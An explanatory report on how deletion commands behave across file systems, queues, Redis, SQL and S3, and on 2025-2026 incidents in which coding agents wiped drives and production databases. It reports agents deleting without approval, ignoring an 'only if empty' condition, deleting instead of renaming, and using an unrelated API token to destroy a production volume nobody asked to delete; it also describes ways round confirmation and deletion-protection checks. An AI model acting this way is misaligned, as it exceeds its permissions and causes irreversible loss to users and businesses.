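- jpluimers (2016), in *Windows*, complained that some posts online recommend del for removing a junction. It deletes everything in the linked folder and leaves the junction.

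A language model may well have learned from posts like the ones jpluimers criticises. These three reports describe particular programs at particular times, and later versions may behave differently. Still, they show that an agent can't assume that all deletion tools on Windows follow the same rule.

Attackers can use junctions to make a program delete the wrong files. Microsoft gives the example of a Windows service that clears its temporary folder with full system rights. If an attacker replaces the folder with a junction to System32, where Windows keeps essential files, the service deletes those files instead. Of the 42 path-redirection flaws Microsoft published in 2024, 32 relied on junctions an attacker had made. Microsoft's RedirectionGuard blocks such junctions by recording whether an administrator created them. It works only in programs that enable it, and Microsoft intends it for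 services with high privileges. It would not protect an agent running ordinary commands from a junction that the user made and forgot.

### Emptying a drive and formatting it

Deleting all the files on a drive leaves the file system in place, with the drive's name and settings. Formatting replaces the file system with a new, empty one. The difference matters for "wipe the drive" because a deletion can spare some files, while formatting applies to the whole volume. Formatting on Linux also normally gives the volume a new identifier, so a computer set up to find the drive by its old identifier won't attach it at the next startup. Recreating the cache folder with the wrong permissions causes the same kind of breakage.

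Whether old data can be recovered depends on the type of format. A quick format in Windows writes new file-system records and leaves most of the old data on the disk until something overwrites it. Since Windows Vista, a full format has also written zeros across the volume, so recovery software can't retrieve the old data. A user who wants to sell the computer needs a full format or an erase command built into the drive, neither of which is needed just to free up space.

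Both Windows and Linux can make a drive appear as a folder, and then the two kinds of command overlap. Microsoft's *Explorer.exe Still Shows Files on a Mounted Volume After Being Deleted* describes an older version of Windows in which deleting such a folder deleted the files on the drive, and emptying the Recycle Bin made the loss permanent. Because the files were still visible after the folder was deleted, a user might conclude that only the connection to the drive had been removed.

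### Queues, caches, databases and buckets

Hosted systems make the separation more explicit than file systems do. The table covers Amazon SQS and RabbitMQ, which hold queues of messages between programs; Redis, a fast database that keeps its data in memory; SQL, the language of most databases; and Amazon S3, which stores files as "objects" in containers called buckets. The last column lists only the recovery options built into each system, because separate backups could restore most of these.

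| Command | Contents | Container | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQS PurgeQueue | All messages go, including those a program is still working on | Stays, with its settings | None |
| SQS DeleteQueue | All go | Goes | None; an empty queue can take the name after a minute |
| RabbitMQ purge | Waiting messages go; delivered but unconfirmed ones stay | Stays | None |
| RabbitMQ delete | All go | Goes, with the routes that led to it | None |
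| Redis FLUSHDB | All entries in one numbered database go | Stays | From a saved snapshot or command log, if switched on |
| Redis FLUSHALL | All entries in every numbered database go | All stay | From a command log, if switched on; the command also clears the server's saved snapshot |
| SQL DELETE without WHERE | All rows go | Stays, with structure and permissions | Rollback until the change is committed |
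| SQL TRUNCATE | All rows go | Stays, with structure and permissions | Rollback until commit in PostgreSQL; none in MySQL |
| SQL DROP TABLE | All rows go | Goes, with its indexes and triggers | Rollback until commit in PostgreSQL; none in MySQL |
| S3 "Empty" in the web console | All objects go, with their old versions | Stays, with its settings | None |
| S3 DeleteBucket | Must already be gone | Goes | None; somebody else may take the name |

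"Clear" and "purge" describe the same operation on a queue, but which messages it deletes depends on the system. RabbitMQ's purge leaves messages that a program has received but not yet confirmed. If that program crashes, RabbitMQ puts them back in the queue, so messages the user thought were gone reappear. Amazon's purge deletes those messages too. It can run for up to a minute and may delete messages that arrive during that time, so an order placed just after the user said "clear the queue" can be deleted along with the old ones.

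Deleting the queue affects future messages. In SQS, sending to a missing queue returns an error, which somebody will probably notice. In RabbitMQ, programs usually send messages to an exchange, which routes them to queues. If the only matching queue has been deleted, RabbitMQ drops the messages and, by default, doesn't notify the sender. If an agent misreads "delete the queue", the system could keep losing orders for days.

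Redis has no command for deleting the container, which is a numbered database. These databases, 16 by default, always exist, and the flush commands only empty them. FLUSHDB empties the database the connection is using, while FLUSHALL empties every database on the server.

Even FLUSHDB can delete more than the user intended. Many teams call their Redis server "the cache" because they use it mainly for caching. But web frameworks such as Django can also keep login sessions there, and Sidekiq, a program that runs background tasks for websites, keeps its waiting jobs in Redis. If all of these share a database, an agent that runs FLUSHDB when told to "flush the cache" would log out every customer and cancel emails that the shop hadn't sent yet. The website can rebuild thumbnails from the photographs, but it has no source for rebuilding the list of unsent emails. A careful agent would check the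 names of the entries first and delete only those that belong to the cache.

If Redis was keeping a log of its commands, an administrator can undo the flush by stopping the server, deleting the flush command from the end of the log and restarting. Redis then rebuilds the data from the earlier commands. This fails once Redis has compacted the log.

In SQL, a table is the container and its rows are the contents. DELETE removes the rows that match its WHERE clause, or all rows if it has none. TRUNCATE always removes all rows, usually much faster. DROP TABLE also removes the table's definition, so programs that query the table then fail. PostgreSQL deletes the table's permissions with it, whereas MySQL keeps permissions granted specifically on that table, and they apply again if someone creates a table with the same name.

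Rollback protects less than the table suggests. A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies together, and until someone commits it, they can cancel the whole group. But most database tools commit every command immediately unless the user has opened a transaction first, so an agent that sends a single DELETE through the command line normally can't roll it back. MySQL commits automatically around TRUNCATE and DROP TABLE even inside a transaction, which also makes any earlier changes in that transaction permanent. An agent used to PostgreSQL, where all three commands can be undone before the commit, might open a transaction in MySQL as a precaution and find that it doesn't protect against TRUNCATE or DROP TABLE.

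If the owner of an S3 bucket has switched on versioning, an ordinary delete request only hides an object behind a marker, and the owner can restore it. The "Empty" button in the web console removes the old versions too. "Delete all the files in the bucket" and "empty the bucket" mean the same thing in English, but the user may be able to recover everything or nothing, depending on which method the agent uses.

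Folders in S3 are just shared beginnings of object names, such as "cache/" in "cache/logo.png", so a folder disappears from view when its last object is deleted. Keeping the folder after emptying it requires a placeholder object.

### Safeguards from before agents

People have long had accidents with these commands and built checks to prevent them. The table lists the main checks, the mistake each one catches, and the usual way to bypass it.

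| Safeguard | Mistake it catches | What gets past it | Relies on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on a non-empty container | Deleting a folder or bucket the user thought was empty | `rm -r`, `rmdir /s`, or `aws s3 rb --force` | No |
| `--preserve-root` | A path that has shrunk to the top of the file system | `--no-preserve-root`, or `/*` | No |
| `rm -I` | A deletion larger than the user expected | A later `-f` | Yes |
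| RESTRICT in SQL | Dropping a table that other parts of the database use | CASCADE | No |
| Typing the resource's name | Choosing the wrong item from a list | A request through the API | Yes |
| Deletion protection | Deleting an important database or server | A separate request to switch it off | No |
| Recycle bin | Any deletion the user regrets in time | Most command-line deletions | Yes, to notice |

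An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that programs can send to use a service. The aws command in the top row sends such requests.

GNU rm has checked for the top folder by default since September 2006, when Eggert made `--preserve-root` the default in the same change that dealt with the parent folder. In 2018 Pádraig Brady, who maintains GNU's basic commands, proposed a stronger form, `--preserve-root=all`, which Kylheku (2018), in *RFC*, welcomed with a suggestion about wording. It makes rm skip any folder on its command line at which another drive is attached, so `rm -r` on such a folder would no longer empty the drive. GNU also has `--one-file-system`, which skips other drives that rm meets further down. That option would save a home folder forgotten inside a throw-away copy of a system, but only if the two are on different file systems. Neither `--preserve-root=all`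 nor `--one-file-system` is on by default.

`rm -I` prompts once if the command names more than three files or deletes recursively. The prompt counts the names on the command line, which can be a poor guide to the danger. For `rm -rI cache/*`, GNU's rm prompts about removing 14 arguments, because the shell expands `cache/*` to 12 files, the thumbs folder and the link. For `rm -rI *` in the shop folder, the count is only 3, for the source code, the photographs and the cache. The lower-case `-i` prompts for every item by name, but hardly anyone would read 813 prompts.

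A confirmation question that shows the resolved path can be much more useful. A bug in Windows NT 3.5 made del target the parent folder when the user put quotation marks around a folder's path. Microsoft's *Using Quotes with DEL may Delete Wrong Directory Files* shows that a command for c:\directory1\directory2 produced the question "c:\directory1\*, Are you sure (y/n)?" A user who read it could see that the path was too short and answer no. A script that answered yes automatically would have deleted the wrong files.

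Most prompts of this kind don't appear when nobody is at the keyboard. The Open Group's standard requires `rm` to prompt before it deletes a write-protected file, but only if its input comes from a terminal, the text window in which a person types. Harnesses often run commands without a terminal, so the same `rm -r` that would prompt a person about a file they had locked deletes it without prompting. With `-i`, `rm` prompts in any case, and it keeps the file if it gets no answer. But scripts need to run unattended, which is largely why people write `rm -rf` in them, and an agent can learn the habit from those scripts.

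Personal settings are also easy to bypass. A cautious user may set up a shell alias so that typing `rm` runs `rm -I`, and Brady intended his stronger check to be used the same way. In GNU's `rm`, a later `-f` cancels an earlier `-I`, so if that user or an agent types `rm -rf cache`, `rm` doesn't ask for confirmation. Bash also ignores aliases by default when it runs a script or a single command for another program.

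RESTRICT and CASCADE control what happens when other parts of a database depend on a table. In PostgreSQL, RESTRICT is the default, and DROP TABLE fails if a view (a stored query that looks like a table) is built on the table or another table refers to it. The error alerts users who have forgotten these dependencies. Adding CASCADE prevents the error, but its effect depends on the verb. `DROP TABLE customers CASCADE` removes the customers table and the rule linking orders to customers, but it leaves the orders. `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` deletes every row in both tables, so it destroys more data even though it keeps the tables themselves. In MySQL, DROP TABLE accepts both words but ignores them, so adding RESTRICT there gives an agent no protection.

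MySQL's command-line program has an optional check on deleting a table's contents. The `--safe-updates` option, also called `--i-am-a-dummy`, makes it reject a DELETE that has neither a LIMIT clause nor a condition on an indexed column. The option doesn't stop TRUNCATE or DROP TABLE.

Websites often make the user type something before a large deletion. Amazon's S3 console asks for the bucket's name before deleting a bucket, and GitHub does something similar for a project. Typing the name slows people down and makes them read which item they have selected. The check is part of the web page, so a program that sends the same deletion through the API bypasses it, and with the right credentials its request takes effect at once. An agent working through a browser would get the prompt, but it can copy the name from the screen as easily as it can press the button.

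Deletion protection doesn't have this weakness, because the service enforces it. When an administrator turns it on for a database in Amazon RDS, a hosted database service, RDS rejects any request to delete that database, from the console or the API, until someone turns protection off. It doesn't depend on anyone reading a question, so it works just as well against a script or an agent. But it covers only the container. Anyone connected to the database with enough rights can still drop every table in it. And an agent whose credentials allow it to change the setting can respond to the error by turning protection off and resending the request.

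## Agents that deleted folders and drives, 2025 to 2026

In late November 2025, a user of Antigravity, a coding tool Google had announced earlier that month, asked its agent to clear a project's cache, and the agent erased his D: drive. Users of other products described similar losses over the following year. The known commands mostly suggest that the path was wrong, rather than that the agent misunderstood the request, as some press reports claimed. Nearly all the details come from users' accounts or from explanations the agents generated afterwards, so they may be unreliable.

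### The cache request that erased drive D:

According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), the user, Tassos M, is a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knows a little web programming. He was building a program that would let him rate photographs and would then sort them into folders by rating. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that the program's server needed a restart, which required deleting its cache, and that he asked the agent to do it.

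How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) reports that the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything below the given path without asking for confirmation. The path was the top of the drive, but the intended target was a folder inside the project, such as `.vite`, where a web development tool keeps files it can rebuild. Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without the user's approval, so he had no chance to stop it.

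How-To Geek reports that he lost everything on the D: drive and that Recuva, a recovery program, couldn't restore most of the media files. The Register reports that he had copies of most of the lost files on another drive. If both are right, he permanently lost much less than the agent deleted.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. Tassos asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete all the files on the drive. In its reply, which Tom's Hardware quotes, the agent said that an `rmdir` command "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive". How-To Geek's explanation, a path-parsing error, also relies on the agent's review of its own logs. A model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake without knowing the real cause, and an accusing question makes an apology likely whatever happened. The agent's claim about the target is still fairly credible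 because the drive was empty, but why the path was shortened to the root is less certain. Zhong and colleagues, who include the case among their 290 reports, attribute it to faulty handling of quotation marks, which would match several later cases. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

Antigravity most likely wiped the D: drive because its command received the wrong path. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reported that the AI "misinterpreted a cache-clearing command", but no ordinary reading of "clear the project cache" covers a whole drive, and the agent named a project folder as its intended target. The phrase does leave unclear whether to delete the cache folder itself or only its contents, and the agent took the riskier reading by using `rmdir /s`, which deletes both. That choice made no difference to the loss, because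 a command that only emptied the folder would also have emptied D: if it had received the same path.

### Quotation marks between two Windows shells

A case from February 2026 shows how a path can shrink in this way. Gizmochina, retelling a Reddit user's account, reports that the user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a script to remove pycache folders. Python stores compiled copies of programs in these folders and can recreate them, so deleting them would have done little harm. The script instead emptied the F: drive, including the user's project files.

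Codex wrote the script for PowerShell, but the script handed the deletion to the older command prompt, `cmd`. The path needed quotation marks of its own inside a longer piece of text that was already in quotation marks. In many programming languages, a backslash before an inner quotation mark makes it part of the text, and Codex used one here. PowerShell uses a backtick for that purpose and gives the backslash no special meaning. This command, from another Codex case, has the same form:

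```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

PowerShell ends the text at the second quotation mark, just after the backslash. That text contains `rmdir /s /q \`, and on Windows a lone backslash means the top of the current drive. The folder's name follows as a separate item, so it no longer limits the deletion.

Four other Windows users have described losses that may have the same cause. The `qa,comma` command comes from *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Two of the other users had Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Seif Maloufi posted *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, and the other Cursor user posted *Agent wiped D*. The fourth user reported in *CRITICAL BUG* that Antigravity had erased a C: drive on 21 July 2026. The table gives the users' own accounts, except that the first is second-hand.

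| Product and drive | Request or task | Reported loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, F: | Remove pycache folders | Contents of the drive | Some files, from backups |
| Codex, E: | Delete one test folder during a cleanup | Almost everything in the workspace | Not stated |
| Cursor, C: | Clean the Expo, Android and build caches | About 300 GB, including personal folders | About 250 GB, most of it corrupted |
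| Antigravity, C: | Delete the working folders created in this session | Windows and the user's files | Most files, from cloud copies |
| Cursor, D: | Delete the files downloaded in this session | About 80 GB | None |

The Codex case on E: has the clearest evidence of what the agent was attempting, because the post includes the exact command. The agent was trying to delete one small test folder, `qa,comma`. The command ran for about 14 seconds before timing out. It left the larger workspace folder in place but deleted almost everything in it.

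The user suggests that the path had become a single dot, meaning the current folder. This would explain why the workspace itself survived, since Windows can't remove the folder a program is working in but can remove its contents. Given the form of the command, the path could also have been a lone backslash, but then the deletion should have started at the top of E:, and the post mentions losses only in the workspace. Either way, the command deleted something other than what the agent had planned.

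Maloufi didn't post the exact commands, so the diagnosis in that case is based on its resemblance to other reports. Cursor's staff replied that PowerShell and `cmd` interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently, that this can reduce a path to the top of the drive, and that they were already tracking this as a known class of bug. They gave this explanation before seeing the commands, which they requested in the same reply. It is still stronger evidence than an agent's apology, because the staff had other reports to compare.

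In the first post of the thread, the Antigravity user reported a total and irreversible loss and blamed the agent for acting without approval. In a later post, the user said most of the files had been recovered from cloud storage, and described how users get into the habit of clicking "approve" during a long, smooth session. The likely cause is much the same in both accounts. The request was to delete "the local working folders created in this session", which plainly doesn't cover Windows. A message in the thread, presented as the agent's explanation, gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`, with the same lone backslash as in the F: case.

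### How a failed deletion led to a larger one

In the Cursor case on the D: drive, the user had asked the agent to turn a website into a desktop program, and later asked it to delete the files it had downloaded for the job. The first attempt failed harmlessly because the program was still running and Windows locks files that are in use. The agent then tried again with `rmdir /s /q`, going through PowerShell and `cmd`. According to the user, the quotation marks were wrong and the command ran on the whole drive.

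Locking also limited the damage by protecting folders that belonged to running programs, such as the game launcher Steam. Windows deleted unlocked folders at once. Cursor's staff agreed that the deletion sounded like the quoting bug, and the user confirmed that the command had run automatically.

"The files downloaded in this session" is a slightly loose phrase, and an agent could include an extra file or miss one. But by the user's account, the first attempt targeted the right files and failed only because of the lock. On the second attempt, the agent kept the same interpretation of the request but used a more forceful command with a wrong path. Closing the program first would have made that command unnecessary.

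The user's proposed rule, that an agent should never widen a deletion after a failure, is sensible but wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent probably didn't intend to widen anything. The command looked like another attempt on the same folder. A reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread about a similar loss, makes the general point that such a command looks fine until the path resolves to the top of the drive.

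### Folder names with a second meaning

Mac and Linux users have lost home folders through the tilde, which stands for the home folder even when a file or folder has that name. Someone who wants to delete such an item has to show that the tilde is a name:

```
rm -r ~
rm -r ./~
```

The first line deletes the home folder, and the second deletes the item called "~" in the current folder. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include two cases in which Claude Code deleted a home folder this way. In one of them, the agent had created the folder called "~" itself. An agent can make such a folder by accident if it passes a path like `~/cache` to a program that doesn't expand the tilde. It then has a good reason to remove the folder, but the obvious command deletes the home folder instead. This is another wrong path, because the agent had the right folder in mind.

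On Windows, PowerShell treats square brackets as a wildcard, so it reads the folder name `photos[1]` as a pattern that matches `photos1`. One Cursor user reported that Remove-Item commands with unescaped brackets wiped an F: drive instead of a project folder deep inside it. Remove-Item's `-LiteralPath` option turns wildcards off, and the user who lost the Codex workspace recommended it for all agent deletions.

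Windows also reserves the name "nul" for a device that discards any output sent to it. The Unix equivalent is `/dev/null`, and Claude Code has left stray files called "nul" on Windows machines by using the Unix form there. These files are hard to delete by ordinary means. When an agent in OpenCode, another coding tool, ran `rmdir` on that name, it deleted all the project folders on a K: drive. The two reports involve different products, but together they suggest how a harmless mistake in one command can lead to a dangerous attempt to clean it up.

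### The wrong current folder

Some harnesses keep one shell open throughout a session, so if the agent enters a folder in one tool call, the next call starts there. The agent's commands then depend on a location it may not have checked for some time. In one report, Claude Code was working in a folder called `Builds/Xcode` when the user interrupted it. Interrupting an agent ought to be safe, but this interruption reset the shell to the top of the project, and `rm -rf *`, meant for the build folder, ran there instead.

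A second report describes the same confusion between a build folder and the top of a project. This time Claude Code also deleted the `.git` folder, and with it more than 76 commits (saved versions of the code) that existed nowhere else. It then discarded the remaining code while trying to recover. The loss of `.git` suggests that the command was not `rm -rf *`, which would normally have left this hidden folder in place.

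Commands that aren't meant for deletion can also delete files. A Copilot user reported that the agent ran the setup commands for Vite, a web development tool, in the wrong folder, and that this deleted every file in the user's development directory. A check that looks only for words like "rm" and "rmdir" would miss the setup commands.

### Junctions that led to personal folders

In one case on Windows, Claude Code was using the correct path to remove worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. The project used pnpm, a package manager that relies heavily on links to avoid storing the same files many times. According to the report, the deletion followed junctions (links from one folder to another) and permanently removed folders from the user's Windows profile, where personal files are kept.

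In the earlier notation, $P$ was the worktrees and everything really inside them, while $C$ also included folders that only appeared to be inside them. This counts as a wrong path because the agent had chosen the right containers. Showing the user the resolved path of each worktree wouldn't have revealed the problem, since each path would have been correct and the junctions were somewhere below it. A useful check would have had to search the worktrees for links before the deletion started.

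### Clear requests that agents failed to follow

Other agents' commands worked as planned, but the plan was wrong. One user asked Claude to remove a folder only if it was empty. The folder contained files, but Claude deleted it with `rm -rf`. Claude may have mistaken the files for duplicates, but no other copies existed.

Here $U$ was the empty set, because the user didn't want anything deleted from a folder that held files. The agent planned to delete the folder and did so, which makes this a wrong referent. But "only if it is empty" has one natural meaning, and plain `rmdir` would have enforced it without any interpretation. The agent seems to have dropped the condition or decided that it didn't matter.

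The same is true of several other cases in the collection:

- Claude Code deleted years of teaching resources during a reorganisation, when it should have archived the files that didn't fit any category.
- Copilot deleted a directory instead of renaming it, and the user lost a day's work.
- Another Copilot user asked the agent to move a file, and it proposed deleting the entire folder. An approval prompt stopped that one.

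The agent may have treated deletion as a step towards the goal, even though "rename" clearly doesn't mean "delete". An agent can rename a directory by creating a new one, copying everything across and deleting the old one. If it skips the copying, or the copying fails and it doesn't check, it deletes files that it hasn't copied.

One of the more painful losses came from a failed copy, not from the wording of the command or the path. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, was copying documents that the user kept in iCloud, Apple's online storage. iCloud can keep a document online and leave only a placeholder on the computer. The agent copied zero-byte placeholders, which were containers without their contents, and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 sensitive legal documents. Comparing the sizes of the copies with those of the originals would probably have exposed the mistake.

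### Requests with more than one reading

A few cases do depend on wording. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user says they asked the agent to close any process using a workspace folder so that they could delete the workspace. The agent instead ran destructive commands that deleted two months of project work. It may have treated the reason for the request as part of the request. The post doesn't include the command, so the agent could instead have understood the request but got the path wrong.

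Another user reported that Claude had repeatedly taken ambiguous feedback on a document as an instruction to delete things. Cleanup requests carry a similar risk, because the agent has to decide what counts as clutter. During one cleanup, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, deleted a folder called `.git.bak`. The folder held the project's local history, though it was named like a leftover backup, and the user could restore it only from a file system snapshot. Asking about the folder first would probably have prevented the loss.

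### How Zhong and colleagues sorted 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out which kind of mistake is common, something individual stories can't show. Their study for SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference, used 290 reports. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government list of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28, and eight other harnesses for the remaining 35.

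They read 100 reports themselves to work out a set of labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and they used its labels to check their own for the first 100 and as a first draft for the other 190. They reviewed the agent's labels by hand and adjusted the definitions as they went.

Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness, such as a permission setting that doesn't work, without showing any damage. The impact figures cover only the first two groups, 207 reports in all. Of these, 44% involved overwritten files, 39% deleted files, and 17% leaked secrets. The study's evidence on deletion therefore comes from at most about 80 reports.

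In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Most users noticed at once, but 10% found out only later. Deleted code can be easy to miss because deleting faulty code also removes its error messages.

The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. In 130 of these, it took a wrong action, in the overlapping categories described earlier: wrong goal (76), wrong scope (50) and incorrect tool use (27). In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 the harness had cut the instruction from the model's working text while shortening a long session (again with some overlap). A condition such as "only if empty" can be lost the same way if the user gave it hours earlier. In 21 reports, the model followed instructions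 that an attacker had planted.

The 40% share of permanent losses given earlier covers overwritten files as well as deleted ones, and Zhong and colleagues don't give a separate figure for deletions. Whether a loss looks permanent can also depend on when somebody asks. In the Antigravity cases, both users' files looked lost at first, but most of the files turned out to have copies elsewhere.

### Is ambiguous language the main cause?

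Ambiguous requests are probably not the main cause of these incidents. Wrong goals and wrong scopes are far more common than incorrect tool use, and both suggest that the agent misunderstood what the user wanted, but an agent can pursue a wrong goal even when the request is clear. The wrong goals include the deleted teaching resources and the directory that Copilot should have renamed. Of the 290 one-line summaries that Zhong and colleagues published, only one mentions ambiguous wording, the case of the misread feedback. A one-line summary could easily omit such a detail, but if ambiguity were the main cause, more than one summary should mention it.

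The largest losses fit the claim even less well. The summaries include about sixteen separate cases in which an agent deleted much of a drive or of a user's home folder, and none of these is described as the result of a misread request. In nine, the reported cause was a fault in the path or in how the tool handled it: broken quotation marks, a tilde, square brackets, a reserved name, a junction, or a stray slash or extra folder in the command. In the other seven, the cause is not established.

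The range of models is also evidence of a shared technical fault, which explains the similarities among the cases much better than misread requests do. The five Windows cases in the table and the first Antigravity case involve models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in three different products. If the models had misread their requests, they would probably have done so in different ways and on every operating system. But the published details repeatedly involve `rmdir /s /q`, and most involve a command that passed through PowerShell and `cmd`. Some of the resemblance may come from users and staff matching new cases to a known explanation, particularly where nobody posted the command.

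"Misinterpreted" can describe both kinds of mistake, which may be why the claim is so widespread. In *CRITICAL BUG*, the user writes that the agent misinterpreted the path to a local directory, which is quite different from misinterpreting a sentence. In the F: case, the misinterpretation happened between two shells, after the model had finished writing.

The evidence is likely to miss harm from ambiguous requests, so it doesn't show that they are harmless. If a user said "delete the cache folder", meant only its contents, and then complained that the website had broken, Zhong and colleagues could have excluded the report because the user had requested the deletion. Small losses may never become public, because a user may just recreate a missing folder, and someone who suspects their own wording is less likely to report a bug. Users also tend to describe the damage in more detail than the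 request. One commenter in Maloufi's thread complained that people with such stories never post the prompt.

Public complaints can't provide a failure rate per use either, because nobody knows how many deletions went well. The counts for each product depend on how many people use it and where they report faults, so Claude Code's 97 reports and Copilot's 28 don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. A few events may also be counted twice. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates, but two of their entries seem to describe the same Antigravity deletion, one from the original Reddit post and one from a later analysis. The reports can support the narrower claim that when an agent erases a whole drive or home folder, the cause is more often a wrong path than a misread phrase.

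## Deleted databases and storage volumes

A command can delete only the container it names and still delete too much when the container holds more than the agent or the user knows. Agents had deleted live databases before 2026, including an agent on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. Two cases from early 2026 are more useful here because the people involved described what the container held and how the agent came to delete it.

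### PocketOS and the Railway volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

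The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It found the API token it needed, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request containing the volume's identifier, which began `3d2c42fb`. Railway's API didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

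The volume held the production database and, according to Crane, its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway agree that nobody had asked for a deletion, so there was no phrase for the agent to misread. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) nevertheless blames the agent for misinterpreting its task, in a summary marked as AI-generated. In the earlier notation, $U$ was empty, $P$ was apparently the data in a staging volume, and $C$ was the production data with its backups. The command deleted exactly the volume it named, but the agent was wrong about what that volume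 held.

The evidence for $P$ is the agent's own explanation, which Crane requested afterwards. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. It added, "you never asked me to delete anything". Like the Antigravity apology, this explanation is weak evidence of the real cause, but the guess fits Railway's design. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The deletion request applies to the volume, so an agent thinking of one instance could delete others too. It isn't clear whether PocketOS had a shared volume or the agent used the identifier of a production one.

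Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession because it listed the safety rules the agent had broken. But the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so an agent that read the rule very literally could have deleted the volume without breaking it.

### What Railway recovered and changed

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. He also disputes that the ordinary backups were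 lost, saying a cascading deletion made them look unavailable on the website. He doesn't specify which copy Railway restored.

Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and its customers had little reason to expect that it could. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only volumes deleted through the website. The employee didn't mention disaster backups.

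That earlier case also weakens part of Railway's explanation, Abdelwahab's argument that people know the difference between production and staging whereas agents often don't. antjanlaban had two volumes attached to one database and reports personally deleting the one with the data, and volume identifiers are no more informative to a person than to an agent.

By 1 May, Railway had changed the request so that volumes deleted through the API stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted on the website already did (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

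Deleting a Railway volume is now safer than wiping it. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a replaced volume in *Production Data Loss* and was told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one could not. Railway's *Backups* also warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Emptying a container usually sounds milder than deleting it, so an agent unsure which the user meant might wipe the volume as the cautious option, even though wiping can't be undone on Railway.

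Railway's command-line program has a similar reversal. Railway says the command for deleting a file inside a volume won't run for an AI agent. Its documentation lists no such restriction for the command that deletes the whole volume, which has a `--yes` option to skip the confirmation. This may be because a deleted volume can be recovered for a limited time.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious when they created one. Crane's token covered his whole account, and one limited to staging might well have protected production. But Railway had no read-only tokens, so customers could restrict where an agent worked more easily than what it did there. Railway still had none according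 to a later answer in dimau, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*.

### DataTalks.Club and the replaced state file

On 26 February 2026, a cleanup of duplicates destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data and machine learning engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, managed the platform with Terraform, a program that follows a written description to create and delete cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything recorded there. The command doesn't name any resources, so the container is whatever the current state file lists.

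Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives a timeline, and he added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The deletion came at the end of five steps:

1. Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He added it to the course platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart.
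2. He was using a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing platform, Terraform began creating about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He stopped it partway.
3. He told Claude to delete only the new duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Claude started removing the duplicates individually.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
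5. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish, and Grigorev let it run.

The command deleted the live database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers, all of which Grigorev wanted to keep. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The old state file presumably didn't list the remaining duplicates, because Terraform had created them later on the other laptop, so the command probably deleted none of the resources he wanted to remove.

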